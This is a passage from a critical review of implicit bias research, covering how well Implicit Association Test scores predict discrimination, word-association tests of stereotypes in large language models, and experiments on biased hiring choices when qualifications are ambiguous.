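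The outcomes also suited the single-category test, because 78 percent of them mentioned only the stigmatised group. If an outcome concerns only old people, associations with young people are mostly noise. This match seems to be the test's main advantage, since it was not clearly more reliable than the standard test. On the 28 items that mentioned both groups, where a relative test should do better, each test improved on predictions from stated attitudes for eight items. With so few items, the comparison could easily have missed a modest advantage for either test.

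Axt and colleagues also rescored the standard test using only the trials that showed the stigmatised group. The share of outcomes it predicted rose from 60 to 75 percent, which they take as further evidence that the other group dilutes the score. But they report an average correlation of 0.062 for the rescored test, lower than the 0.079 for the full test. This evidence is shaky because the lower correlation is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the new scoring predicts better.

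Kurdi and colleagues found the reverse ranking, with an average of 0.101 for the standard test and 0.055 for its variants. They pooled the single-category test with several others, including a paper-and-pencil version, so 0.055 is weak evidence about the single-category test alone. A researcher who wants to predict support for a policy on disability has some reason to use a test without a comparison group. Predicting discrimination requires, at a minimum, an outcome that involves both groups.

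### The best-designed studies

Some researchers hope that better studies will find stronger correlations. Kurdi and colleagues picked out studies that had five features:

- predicting behaviour was the main aim
- the behaviour was scored as a relative rating or a difference
- the researchers used the standard IAT or a close relative of it
- the two kinds of words were true opposites, such as "fat" and "thin"
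- the test and the behaviour concerned closely related things

Thirteen studies met all five conditions, and their 24 correlations averaged 0.37. The average correlation was 0.02 in six studies that were low on these features. When the reviewers dropped the requirements for opposite words and relative outcomes, the average fell from 0.37 to 0.23. Dropping the requirements for the type of test and a close match reduced it to 0.13.

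The correlation of 0.37 is probably too high as a forecast for new studies. Its confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.54, and the reviewers chose the five features after seeing that they were associated with higher correlations in the same data. The results may also have influenced some of the features. As the reviewers acknowledge, researchers are more likely to present prediction as their main aim if the test predicted behaviour. A close match between test and behaviour was associated with higher correlations when the people rating the match knew the results, but not reliably when the rater did not. Large studies that fix these features in advance could show whether the estimate is too high.

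### Where equal treatment lies

Even a solid correlation between test scores and a relative outcome does not show who is discriminating against whom. Suppose that people with a race score of 0 smile four more times at a Black interviewer than at a White one, people with a score of 0.35 smile two more times, and people with a score of 0.70 smile equally often at both. The correlation is perfect and in the expected direction, but only the people with the highest bias scores treat the interviewers equally.

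In one of the most cited studies, McConnell and Leibold had White students talk to a Black and a White experimenter, and judges rated the students' friendliness from videotapes. Students' scores on a race Implicit Association Test correlated with the difference in their friendliness towards the two experimenters, which the researchers interpreted as a link between implicit bias and discrimination. Blanton, Jaccard and colleagues (2009), in *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, reanalysed the data and found that the students' behaviour was consistent with a bias in favour of Black people. The correlation was also sensitive to a few extreme participants and to other choices in the analysis.

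Blanton and colleagues also reanalysed a second study, on simulated hiring, and found that race IAT scores improved its predictions only slightly. They asked several other teams for data but did not get most of it in time, so their results do not show how common these problems are.

Carlsson and Agerström (2016), in *A closer look at the discrimination outcomes in the IAT literature*, excluded outcomes in the 2013 review that did not measure discrimination, such as brain activity and voting preferences. In the remaining studies, discrimination averaged close to zero but varied widely. These studies are a poor test of whether the IAT predicts discrimination against Black people, because there was little of it overall. Scores could still predict which group a person favours even when the average is zero, because some people may favour White people and others Black people.

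### Small correlations in large populations

Defenders of the test reply that a small correlation can matter a great deal when many people are affected, or when the same people are affected repeatedly. In their 2015 paper, Greenwald and colleagues point to a rule US courts use, under which hiring one group at less than four-fifths the rate of another can count as evidence of discrimination. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the employer hires half of all applicants, the threshold falls at hiring about 44 percent of the women and 56 percent of the men, which is a correlation of only 0.11 between sex and getting hired.

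But this correlation measures something different from those in the meta-analyses, so one cannot be used in place of the other. The 0.11 is the correlation between the applicant's sex and the outcome, so it measures how much discrimination there is. The meta-analyses correlate decision-makers' test scores with their behaviour, which measures how well the test distinguishes people who discriminate more from those who discriminate less.

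Kurdi and colleagues overlook this distinction in an example about 5.7 million US job openings, each with one male and one female applicant who are equally qualified. They calculate that a correlation of 0.10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions would give men 3.36 million of the jobs and women 2.34 million. But the same correlation is compatible with an even split. Managers one standard deviation above the average bias score might choose the man about 55 percent of the time, and those one standard deviation below about 45 percent, with men and women getting equal numbers of jobs overall. If every manager favoured men to the same degree, many women would lose jobs to equally qualified men, yet the correlation would be zero.

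Greenwald and colleagues use New York data in which police stopped a larger share of Black residents than of White residents, with a gap that varied a lot between precincts. They assume that officers' race scores correlate 0.148 with this gap, the average correlation reported for race in 2013. If every officer scored one standard deviation below average instead of one above, the city-wide gap would shrink by 9,976 stops a year, or 5.7 percent of all stops.

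That would be a substantial change, but the estimate rests on strong assumptions. It applies a correlation from mostly small laboratory studies to police officers, and uses differences between precincts as a stand-in for differences between officers. It also treats the correlation as causal. If officers' scores and their stops both reflect the neighbourhoods they work in, lowering the scores might not change the stops.

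Small disadvantages deserve attention because they add up over repeated encounters. If members of one group get through each encounter unharmed 99 percent of the time and members of another 98 percent, then after 25 encounters about 78 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second will have avoided harm every time. However, the one-point gap in this example is an assumption, and researchers cannot work out the real gap from a correlation between test scores and behaviour. They have to measure it by comparing how people from the two groups are treated.

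The critics answered in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015) that all the meta-analyses agree on the main point, that the scores are not good predictors of racial or ethnic discrimination. In their subtitle, they call the societal significance of the small effects "unknown", which is fair. The effects could add up if they are causal and mostly run in one direction, but the correlations do not establish either.

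The dispute has changed little since then. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* (Passarelli, Mizael and de Rose, 2026) describes the predictive validity of such tests as modest and adds that small effects may still matter to society. It relies on the earlier reviews for this, because the 23 studies it covers are about how behaviour analysts measure and try to change racial bias.

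Neither side supports using one score to identify people who will discriminate, and Kurdi and colleagues advise against using it to decide whom to hire. Suppose an employer predicted that everyone with an above-average score would discriminate more than the average person. By the method in the 2015 paper, that prediction would be right about 62 percent of the time if the correlation were 0.30, and about 54 percent of the time if it were 0.10, as Kurdi and colleagues found. A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time.

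## The word association test for language models

Researchers first looked for associations inside language programs rather than in their answers. These programs store each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used this property to build the Word Embedding Association Test, which applies the logic of the IAT to embeddings.

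The test uses cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. For a word such as "physics", the researcher takes its average similarity to a set of male words and subtracts its average similarity to a set of female words. If the result averages 0.08 for science words and −0.06 for arts words, the gap is 0.14. The researcher divides this gap by the standard deviation of the results across all the science and arts words to get the score. Like an IAT score, it is relative, so the researcher cannot tell from it whether "physics" is close to both sets of words or far from both.

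The method requires access to embeddings, which companies often keep private for their largest models. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) also cites several studies in which bias in a model's embeddings did not reliably match bias in its behaviour. Prompting avoids both problems because the researcher needs only the model's answer.

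### Lists, template and score

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the prompt that most of the later work here builds on or responds to. In the word association test, the model gets two group words, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of other words. It must write one of the group words after each word in the list. In the career version, seven of the listed words concern home and family, such as "wedding" and "relatives", and seven concern work, such as "salary" and "office".

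The researchers took their material from 21 IATs: nine on race, four on gender, three on religion and five on what they call health, which includes age, weight, and healthy and unhealthy food. They replaced pictures with words, using "black" and "white" instead of photographs of faces. For each prompt they shuffled the word list and randomised which group word came first. This guards against position bias, a model's tendency to favour an option because of its place in the prompt. They also worded the instruction in three ways and, in a fourth version, replaced the listed words with synonyms. In every version they told the model not to add any other text.

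One of GPT-4's answers in the science version, where the group words were "girl" and "boy", came out like this:

| Words in the list | Given to "girl" | Given to "boy" |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 5 | 2 |
| Science | 2 | 5 |

The score adds two shares and subtracts 1:

score = (humanities words given to "girl" / all words given to "girl") + (science words given to "boy" / all words given to "boy") − 1

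The score for this answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means the answer follows the stereotype completely, −1 means it reverses the stereotype completely, and 0 means both group words got the same mix of words. The article describes GPT-4 in this answer as "250% more likely" to associate science with boys than girls, but five against two is 2.5 times as often, or 150% more.

The denominator of each share is the number of times the model used the group word. The article's example mistakenly divides by the length of the word lists instead. The model pairs Julia with 3 of 7 wedding words and Ben with 6 of 7 office words, and the article calculates 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. But the model must also have paired Ben with the other four wedding words and Julia with the other office word, so Julia appears 4 times and Ben 10 times. The correct score is 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35.

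The gap between the two calculations grows when a model rarely uses one of the group words. If it writes "Julia" after "wedding" and "Ben" after the other 13 words, the formula gives 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = 0.54, a high score that depends on a single word. Dividing by the length of the lists instead would give 0.14.

If the model never uses "Julia", the first share is 0/0 and the score is undefined. The researchers may have handled this by adding a small constant to the denominators, since perfectly stereotyped answers score 0.998 instead of 1 in the supplement to Bai and colleagues' article. In that case, writing "Ben" after all 14 words would score about 0 + 7/14 − 1 = −0.5, which would count as strongly opposed to the stereotype even though the answer treats every word alike.

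### Results from eight models

Bai and colleagues wanted to test models that look unbiased when asked directly. GPT-4 was their main example because it correctly answered "not enough info" to 98 percent of questions that invited a stereotype but lacked the information needed to answer them.

In spring 2024 they ran the word association test on two models from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and four based on Meta's Llama. They ran four versions of the test 50 times each for each of 21 stereotypes on every model, for a total of 33,600 prompts. The average score was about 0.27. If a model uses each group word seven times, this means it places about 4.4 of every seven words in line with the stereotype, compared with 3.5 by chance.

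The averages differed reliably from zero for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. These are some of the eight-model averages in the supplement:

| Test | Original | First rewording | Second rewording | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" or "white", good and bad words | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| "Dark" or "light" skin tone, good and bad words | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Black or White family names, good and bad words | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
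| Disability, good and bad words | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Age, good and bad words | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Gender, home and career | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Gender, humanities and science | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Sexual orientation, good and bad words | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Not all of the 19 results show prejudice against the stigmatised group. The article acknowledges that the models tended to give the pleasant words to gay people. It also reports a small association between African American family names and negative words, but the averages in the supplement are slightly below zero in all four versions, which would indicate the opposite association.

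Some scores depend heavily on the wording. Replacing the words about home and career with synonyms cut the average score from 0.36 to 0.14, and GPT-4's score from 0.76 to 0.17. On Arab and Muslim names, GPT-4 scored 0.56 in a pilot study. It scored exactly −1 in all 50 runs of the original wording a few months later, and between 0.12 and 0.21 in the other three versions. Scores that vary this much are weak evidence of GPT-4's view of Arabs. A coding error could even be responsible, because the supplement lists "hate" and "torture" among the words meant for the advantaged groups. The results for "black" and "white", skin tone and disability vary much less.

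The 33,600 prompts are strong evidence about these eight models and word lists, but much weaker evidence about other models or other ways of asking, because fifty runs of one model on one test are repeated measurements of the same thing.

Larger models tended to score higher. With the original wording, the averages ranged from 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models can hold more complex associations, and that alignment training may have erased some of them from smaller ones. The smallest models may also score low because they are worse at sorting words, since a model that assigns the two names haphazardly will score near zero too. *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2024) extended this line of testing to more than 50 models and found that newer and larger ones were not automatically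 less biased, with some scoring higher than their predecessors.

Bai and colleagues also compared GPT-4's scores with those from an embedding test. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 across stereotypes, after the researchers averaged the scores for each stereotype. The second figure is higher because averaging removes noise, but with only 21 stereotypes, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The embeddings came from a separate OpenAI product because GPT-4's own are not public.

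The open model Llama 3 8B allowed a fairer comparison because the answers and embeddings came from the same model. The researchers found almost no reliable correlation across individual prompts. Across stereotypes, the correlation depended on which of the model's 32 layers (successive stages of processing) supplied the embeddings. It was highest in layer 13, at 0.73, and an unreliable 0.30 in the last layer. The embedding test and the prompt test therefore seem to overlap, but neither can replace the other.

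### How far the analogy with the IAT goes

In the IAT, each item has a correct key, and researchers infer bias from how fast people sort the items. In the word association test, the researcher openly asks the model to pair words, with no correct answer or time pressure, and infers bias from the pairings.

A better human comparison may be Devine's students, who wrote down the cultural stereotype of Black people whether or not they believed it. Someone given the list with Julia and Ben on paper might well put "wedding" with Julia because that seems to be the expected answer. A model's answer could likewise reflect knowledge of a stereotype, and the score does not distinguish knowing the stereotype from applying it to people.

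Bai and colleagues are cautious about the analogy with the IAT. In their 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, they called the measure "LLM Implicit Bias", but in the published article they call it a word association test and warn against comparing its scores with human IAT scores. They recommend it as a first indicator of where to look for discrimination. They also do not regard zero as the ideal score, because a model that knew no stereotypes could not recognise one in a text.

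The instruction may also push models toward extreme answers. A model that sees two group words and two obvious kinds of word in the list can assign one kind to each group, so it only has to choose which kind goes with which group. A result in the supplement suggests that this happens. In the first rewording of the test on Black and White family names, Claude 3 Opus averaged −0.162 over 50 runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.438 to 0.114. That is about as much spread as possible for a score between −1 and 1. The figures are consistent with 50 answers that all split the words perfectly, with the unpleasant words going to the Black family name 21 times and to the White one 29 times.

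So a model can sort the words completely without consistently preferring one direction, which makes a perfect score on a single answer weak evidence of bias. The average over many shuffled runs is more informative, but it mostly shows how consistently the model leans one way, not how strongly. A slight leaning may be enough to decide every choice, as with the managers who had to pick Mark or Anna.

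In the article's most dramatic example, GPT-4 gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". The researchers note that people do not show the association with such certainty. The format could explain why the split is so complete, but not why it had the same direction in all 50 runs with the original wording.

Racial prejudice in the training text might explain these results. Another explanation might be that "black" and "white" are also colours, and the prompt never mentions people. English writers have long used white for innocence and black for grief, which would affect the tests on good and bad words and on guilt. In the weapons test, the model has to choose "black" or "white" for objects such as a revolver, a cannon and a bottle, and many guns are black. Abramski and colleagues raise the same problem of double meanings for their own method.

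Family names avoid the ambiguity, and with them the average score falls to about zero. This doesn't show that the models are unbiased, because many White people are also called Johnson or Carter, so some of the names only weakly indicate race. But the drop does make the scores for "black" and "white" poor evidence of what a model associates with Black people. The gender tests don't have this problem, since "Julia" and "uncle" can hardly refer to anything but people, so their moderate scores are easier to interpret.

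Scores also depend on the rest of the prompt. GPT-4's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.24 when the prompt included an instruction to treat people from different groups equally. The model may have been suppressing an association, or it may have inferred from the instruction which answers the user wanted. The original prompt contains no such instruction, but its results are open to the same uncertainty.

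Jessica Hullman (2024) objects more broadly in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* that a language model learns which words go together, so it would be surprising if nobody could find a prompt that brings out an unwelcome pairing. Hullman adds that some pairings are accurate or useful, such as the historical fact that more men than women worked outside the home. And because researchers have no agreed way to sample prompts, models or training runs, it is "not too hard" to find a large effect. Hullman does not accuse Bai and colleagues of picking their prompts to get one, since they started from existing tests. Still, the drop from 0.36 to 0.14 with synonyms supports the general point. An average score describes only the prompts tested, and few users ever ask a chatbot to attach names to a list of nouns.

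### Free associations instead of forced pairs

Researchers have since changed the test in several ways. *MIST* (2025), for example, introduces a Word Association Bias Test that separates stereotypes about competence, sociability and morality. Abramski and colleagues made a more radical change by no longer asking models to pair groups with words.

The method starts from free association. In an earlier experiment, people saw a cue word and gave the first three words that came to mind. There were about 12,000 cues, each shown 100 times. Researchers later gave the same cues to three models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku, also 100 times each. Nothing in the task indicated to the people or the models that it was about prejudice.

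Abramski and colleagues turned each set of answers into a network, in which a link between two words is stronger the more often one was a response to the other. To simulate how a thought might spread, they gave a starting word such as "woman" a quantity of activation. At each step, every active word kept half of its activation and passed the rest to its neighbours, with more going along stronger links. Activation could therefore reach words that never appeared in the same answer as the starting word. In their simplified example, "doctor" ends up with 0.2 after a start from "woman" and 0.3 after a start from "man", so the network links doctors more strongly with men.

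The gender test used five pairs of starting words, such as "mother" and "father", and 50 adjectives, half stereotypically female and half stereotypically male. The human network and all three model networks showed gender stereotypes, which were strongest overall in the human network. For ethnicity, "african" had relatively negative associations in all four networks. For religion, people's associations were more positive for "christian" than for "muslim", but the opposite was true for Mistral and Llama 3.

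The main advantage of this method over the word association test is that people and models do the same task and get the same kind of score. But the human network pools answers from many people, while each model network comes from one model answering repeatedly, so the comparison can't show whether a model is more or less biased than a typical person.

The results can also depend on how the researchers correct for some words having many more links than others, which they have to do before comparing scores. Two common corrections gave different results for emotions toward American political parties. With one, people appeared to feel more of every emotion toward Republicans, including both joy and sadness. The researchers chose the other because its results fitted a theory of emotions better. They are open about this, but choosing a method by its results makes those results less convincing.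 The two corrections agreed on the general pattern for gender, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, so those findings are more reliable.

Free associations still do not separate knowledge from endorsement. A person who answers "nurse" to the cue "woman" may simply have seen many female nurses.

### The same test in five languages

The original test was only in English. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (Liang and Mahmoud, 2025) translated its words and instruction into Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish, gave all five versions to GPT-4, and used the same formula.

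Age had the highest scores, above 0.75 in every language and close to 1 in Arabic, but it was among the areas where GPT-4 showed the least bias on a standard set of direct questions. Race scored above 0.4 in every language, while gender and religion scored below 0.1 in French. English did fairly well on the direct questions but had high scores on the word association test. The abstract describes English as one of the less biased languages, so this difference is easy to miss.

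The study shows that a score from an English prompt may not hold for users who write in another language, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 is more prejudiced in one language than in another. Liang and Mahmoud relied on machine translation and acknowledge that meanings may have shifted. Grammatical gender could also affect the scores. The French words for physics, chemistry and biology are all feminine, which might make GPT-4 more likely to pair them with a woman's name and so lower the score for the science stereotype. Checking this would require word lists that native speakers had balanced for grammatical gender.

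### A version with right answers

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, returned to the structure of the IAT. On each trial, the model sees one word, such as "salary", and two pairings, and has to pick the pairing that contains the word's category. In the congruent block, the pairings might be "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". In the incongruent block, they would be "Female + Career" and "Male + Family". "Salary" belongs with career in both blocks, so each trial has a right answer. If the model makes more mistakes when career is paired with "Female", the stereotype is interfering with the task.

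The analysis has two stages because models sometimes refuse or give an unusable answer. The first stage estimates how often the model gives a valid answer, and the second compares accuracy between the blocks using only valid answers. Earlier scoring could count unusable answers as a lack of bias. In the test on guilt, for example, one of Bai and colleagues' eight models gave no usable answers with the original wording, and their average includes it as a zero, the score of an unbiased model. Excluding that model would raise the average from 0.49 to 0.56.

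Cohen and Kincaid tested three models from 2025, with 80 trials per block. The table gives the estimated loss of accuracy in the incongruent block, in percentage points, with the range that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value under their statistical model:

| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 (2.6 to 17.3) | 2.0 (0.3 to 5.7) |
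| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 (0.2 to 4.9) | 0.2 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.7) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.7) |

For Claude Sonnet 4, a loss of 8.6 points is about seven extra mistakes in 80 trials. The other effects are small or indistinguishable from zero. Separating out the invalid answers made little difference because there were few and they were spread almost evenly between the blocks. GPT-5 had the most, with 5 out of 80 in every block. Separating them out would matter more for a model that refused mainly when the pairings went against a stereotype, or mainly when they followed one.

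This design answers the objection that the model is only following instructions, because following them perfectly produces a score of zero. But the task is easy, so a capable model may get nearly everything right however strongly it associates men with careers. People who are good at switching between tasks get smaller IAT scores for a similar reason. Skill at following instructions therefore lowers the interference score, whereas in the word association test it probably makes the sorting tidier and the answers more extreme. GPT-5's result is compatible with weak associations or with strong ones that did not interfere with its answers, so Cohen and Kincaid do not treat it as proof of neutrality.

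The study is also small. It covers two gender stereotypes, with one wording of the prompt and a single run of each block. So the result for Claude Sonnet 4 might change with a different phrasing, as several of GPT-4's scores did. A sorting task hard enough that even the best models made some mistakes would be more likely to reveal associations.

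## Biased choices by people when the right answer is unclear

The tests described so far infer bias from response times or word pairings. Another group of experiments records choices about people, such as whether to recommend an applicant or whom to sit beside. Their premise is that many people want to be fair, or at least look fair, so they discriminate mainly when they have another plausible reason for their choice. Psychologists call this situation attributional ambiguity, because an observer could attribute the choice to more than one cause.

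Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed the best-known version of this idea, the theory of aversive racism, to explain discrimination by White Americans who sincerely support racial equality. According to the theory, many of these people also have negative feelings about Black people, which they may not admit even to themselves. They treat Black people fairly when the right decision is obvious, because discriminating would conflict with how they see themselves, but their negative feelings can lead them to discriminate when the right decision is unclear.

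### Strong, ambiguous and weak applicants

In 1988–89, and again in 1998–99, Dovidio and Gaertner asked White students to evaluate an applicant for a job as a peer counsellor at their university. Each student read about one applicant, either Black or White, whose qualifications were clearly strong, clearly weak or somewhere in between.

The students did not discriminate against Black applicants whose qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak. When the qualifications were ambiguous, 76 percent of students recommended the White applicant, but only 45 percent recommended a Black applicant with the same qualifications. The later students expressed less prejudice on a questionnaire than the earlier ones, but still discriminated when the qualifications were ambiguous. Dovidio and Gaertner concluded that subtle discrimination can persist while stated prejudice declines.

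The size of the gap is uncertain because experiments like this are usually small. If 30 students judged each version, a gap of 31 percentage points would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 8 to 54. Samples of that size can show that discrimination continued, but not whether it shrank somewhat over the decade.

There is also a simpler explanation for why the gap appears only in the ambiguous case. Suppose that students' impressions of an applicant follow a bell curve, and that they recommend anyone who makes a good enough impression. Rates of 76 and 45 percent then mean that the Black applicant's impressions are lower by about 0.83 standard deviations. The table applies the same disadvantage to strong and weak applicants, using invented rates for the White ones:

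| Qualifications | White applicant recommended | Black applicant recommended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (invented) | 95% | 79% | 16 |
| Ambiguous (observed) | 76% | 45% | 31 |
| Weak (invented) | 10% | 2% | 8 |

The gap in recommendations is largest for middling applicants even though the bias is the same at every level of applicant strength and nobody is trying to look fair. Bias has little room to change the decision when an applicant is strong enough that almost everyone recommends them, or weak enough that almost no one does. A small experiment could easily miss gaps of 8 or 16 points. The result is therefore decent evidence that the students discriminated in unclear cases, but weaker evidence that they did so because those cases offered an excuse.

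Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner reported a similar result for college admissions in 2002. Discrimination again appeared when an applicant's credentials were mixed, but mainly among students who scored relatively high on a prejudice questionnaire. This supports the claim that ambiguity matters, but fits less well with the claim that people who discriminate sincerely reject prejudice.

### A film as an excuse

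In 1979 Snyder and colleagues tested the role of excuses more directly. Participants chose whether to watch a film next to a disabled person or next to a person without a disability. Some learned that the same film was showing in both places, and others that the films were different. Most sat with the disabled person when the films were the same, but most avoided the disabled person when the films were different and they could say that they preferred the other film.

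Taste in films cannot explain this result, as long as the researchers vary which film is on which screen. If people cared only about the films, about half would sit beside the disabled person across both arrangements combined. A larger share sitting elsewhere means the disabled person's presence affected some of the choices.

The bell-curve explanation doesn't work here either. If everyone had the same slight reluctance to sit with a disabled person, it would affect their choice most when the films were identical, because they would have no other reason to prefer one seat. But in that case, most people sat with the disabled person.

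However, the reversal could happen without anyone needing an excuse if people differ in how strongly they feel. Imagine 100 participants, of whom 60 would slightly prefer to sit with the disabled person and 40 would strongly prefer not to. When both screens show the same film, the 60 sit with the disabled person. When the films differ, the 60 care more about the film than the seat, so about 30 of them choose the other screen because they prefer its film. The 40 avoid the disabled person whatever is showing, so 70 people now sit elsewhere, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

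Under this explanation, 40 people would still avoid someone because of a disability, but they would do so openly in both conditions rather than only when they had an excuse. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to observe the same person in both conditions.

### Why one choice proves nothing

A participant who sits away from the disabled person may have wanted to avoid them or may just have preferred the other film. The choice alone doesn't show which, and asking the participant won't settle it, because "I preferred the film" could be true, mistaken or a lie. When each person makes only one choice, as with the managers who saw only Mark or only Anna, the bias can be detected only in the group's choices as a whole.

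More choices from the same person can settle whether that person's choices follow a suspicious pattern. Cunningham and de Quidt (2022), in *Implicit Preferences*, describe a hiring manager who compares men and women with either an MBA or a PhD:

| Applicants | Manager chooses |
|---|---|
| Woman with an MBA, man with an MBA | Woman |
| Woman with a PhD, man with a PhD | Woman |
| Woman with an MBA, man with a PhD | Man |
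| Woman with a PhD, man with an MBA | Man |

Each of these decisions would be easy to defend on its own, but together they are inconsistent with any fixed ranking of the four applicants. The manager chooses the woman with an MBA over the man with an MBA, that man over the woman with a PhD, that woman over the man with a PhD, and the man with a PhD over the woman with an MBA. The manager can't be choosing on qualifications alone, because when the qualifications differ, the man wins whether he has the MBA or the PhD. A simple preference for men can't explain the choices either, because the woman wins whenever the qualifications are equal.

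Cunningham and de Quidt explain such patterns by dividing the value of an option into two parts:

u(x, z) = v(x) + Σ xᵢ κᵢ θᵢ(x, z)

Here x is the option under consideration and z is the option it is compared with. The explicit value v(x) depends only on x. The second part adds up the person's implicit preferences over attributes such as gender. For each attribute i, xᵢ is 1 or −1 (for example, man or woman), κᵢ is the direction of the implicit preference (1, 0 or −1), and θᵢ is its influence in this comparison. The key assumption is that an implicit preference has more influence when the options also differ in other ways, which the researchers call dilution.

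Suppose that the manager values both degrees equally and explicitly rates women 2 points higher than men, but has an implicit preference for men. If the applicants differ only in gender and θ is 0.5, the man gains 0.5 points and the woman loses 0.5. Her lead shrinks from 2 points to 1, so she still gets the job. If their degrees also differ and θ rises to 1.5, the man gains 1.5 points and the woman loses 1.5. He then leads by 1 point and gets the job.

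This use of "implicit" is about behaviour and does not assume that the manager is unaware of anything. Cunningham and de Quidt show that three quite different explanations lead to the same pattern:

- The manager prefers men but follows a rule against choosing a man over an equally qualified woman.
- The manager prefers men but wants to look fair, and a choice between applicants with different degrees reveals less about that preference.
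- The manager has an unconscious association in favour of men, and can discount it only when gender is the sole difference between the applicants.

In the first two cases, the manager may know why they made the choice. Only the third resembles the popular idea of unconscious bias, and the choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023), an economic theory paper that uses a version of the film experiment as an example, makes a related point about earlier models of such behaviour, in which the same choices often fit several accounts of what someone wants and what they consider a valid justification. These accounts can be completely different.

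Later experiments have looked for these patterns in hiring. Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, designed theirs to rule out dislike of one gender as a motive, leaving beliefs about who would do the job better. Some participants, whom they call explicit discriminators, discriminated even when their choices clearly revealed their beliefs. So at least some people do not need an excuse, as in the imaginary audience of 100. Barron and colleagues also identified implicit discriminators, which suggests that excuses, or something else about less revealing choices, matter to others.

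### Changing what counts as a qualification

A film is an excuse supplied by the situation, but people comparing applicants can also create their own excuse by deciding which qualifications matter most. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) studied this in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, which reports six studies of hiring and college admissions. "Casuistry" here means using acceptable-sounding reasoning to justify a biased decision.

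In one study, men chose between a man and a woman applying for a job in the construction industry. One applicant had more education and the other had more experience. For some participants the man had more education, and for others the woman did. Participants tended to value education more when the man had more of it, so they could justify choosing him either way.

Suppose that 70 out of 100 participants choose the better-educated applicant when that is the man, but only 45 out of 100 do so when it is the woman. If gender made no difference, the two figures should be about the same. The gap suggests that switching the genders would change the decisions of about 25 people in 100, or more if some switched in the opposite direction. But nobody can tell which people these are, because many of the 55 who rejected the educated woman may sincerely value experience more, like the 30 who rejected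 the educated man.

The studies by Norton and colleagues covered both gender and race, and participants sometimes favoured their own group and sometimes another. People can therefore use reweighting to justify any preference, including a wish to help a disadvantaged group. The researchers argue that reweighting makes people look unbiased to themselves as well as to others. Together, the studies support the general result better than the construction job study would alone, but they all come from one team and one article.

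Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) studied reweighting when people judge one applicant at a time. Participants evaluated either a man or a woman for police chief. The applicant was either streetwise, with experience of tough neighbourhoods, or well educated, with good administrative skills. Participants rated how important each kind of qualification was for the job. They tended to rate a qualification as more important when a male applicant had it, and female applicants did not get the same benefit.

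The applicant's gender had no such effect on how participants saw the applicant's traits. They could agree that a woman was streetwise and still decide that a police chief needed other qualities. Participants who considered themselves more objective showed more of this bias, perhaps because they trusted criteria they had adjusted to fit the applicant.

### Fixing the criteria first

If people discriminate by adjusting the criteria, making them choose the criteria in advance should help. Uhlmann and Cohen tested this by having some participants commit to what mattered for the job before they saw an applicant. This eliminated the gender discrimination, as Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) note in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*. When they committed, participants did not know which description, streetwise or educated, would go with the man and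 which with the woman, so they could not choose criteria to suit either.

The original bias did not reappear when a team that included Uhlmann repeated the main police chief experiment about fifteen years later, with a much larger sample and materials from a follow-up. Male participants slightly favoured the female applicant (d = −0.13, where positive values favour men), and female participants showed practically no preference (d = 0.02). The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Participants who considered themselves highly objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of women.

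Of the 194 researchers who made predictions before they knew this result, 184 wrongly expected male participants to discriminate against women.

One explanation for the reversal is that participants guessed what the experiment was about. Those who had taken part in a similar study were more likely to favour women, as were those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs. The researchers leaned toward this explanation because it was men who favoured women, and men are more likely to worry about looking sexist. Attitudes may also have changed since 2005, or the original result may have been due to chance in a small sample.

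If participants did see through the experiment, that affects the whole approach. An excuse is useful only to someone who thinks the observer will accept it, and experienced participants may not expect a psychologist to do so. Field experiments with fictitious résumés largely avoid this problem, because the employers don't know they are in a study.

The replication did not retest the prior commitment result, but it removes much of the reason to rely on it, since commitment cannot eliminate a bias that doesn't exist. *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) offers some support from outside hiring. People's earlier beliefs normally influenced how good they thought the evidence in new scientific studies was, but committing to an evaluation before learning the results removed this link. This makes the mechanism plausible, although judging a scientific study is very different from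 hiring a police chief.

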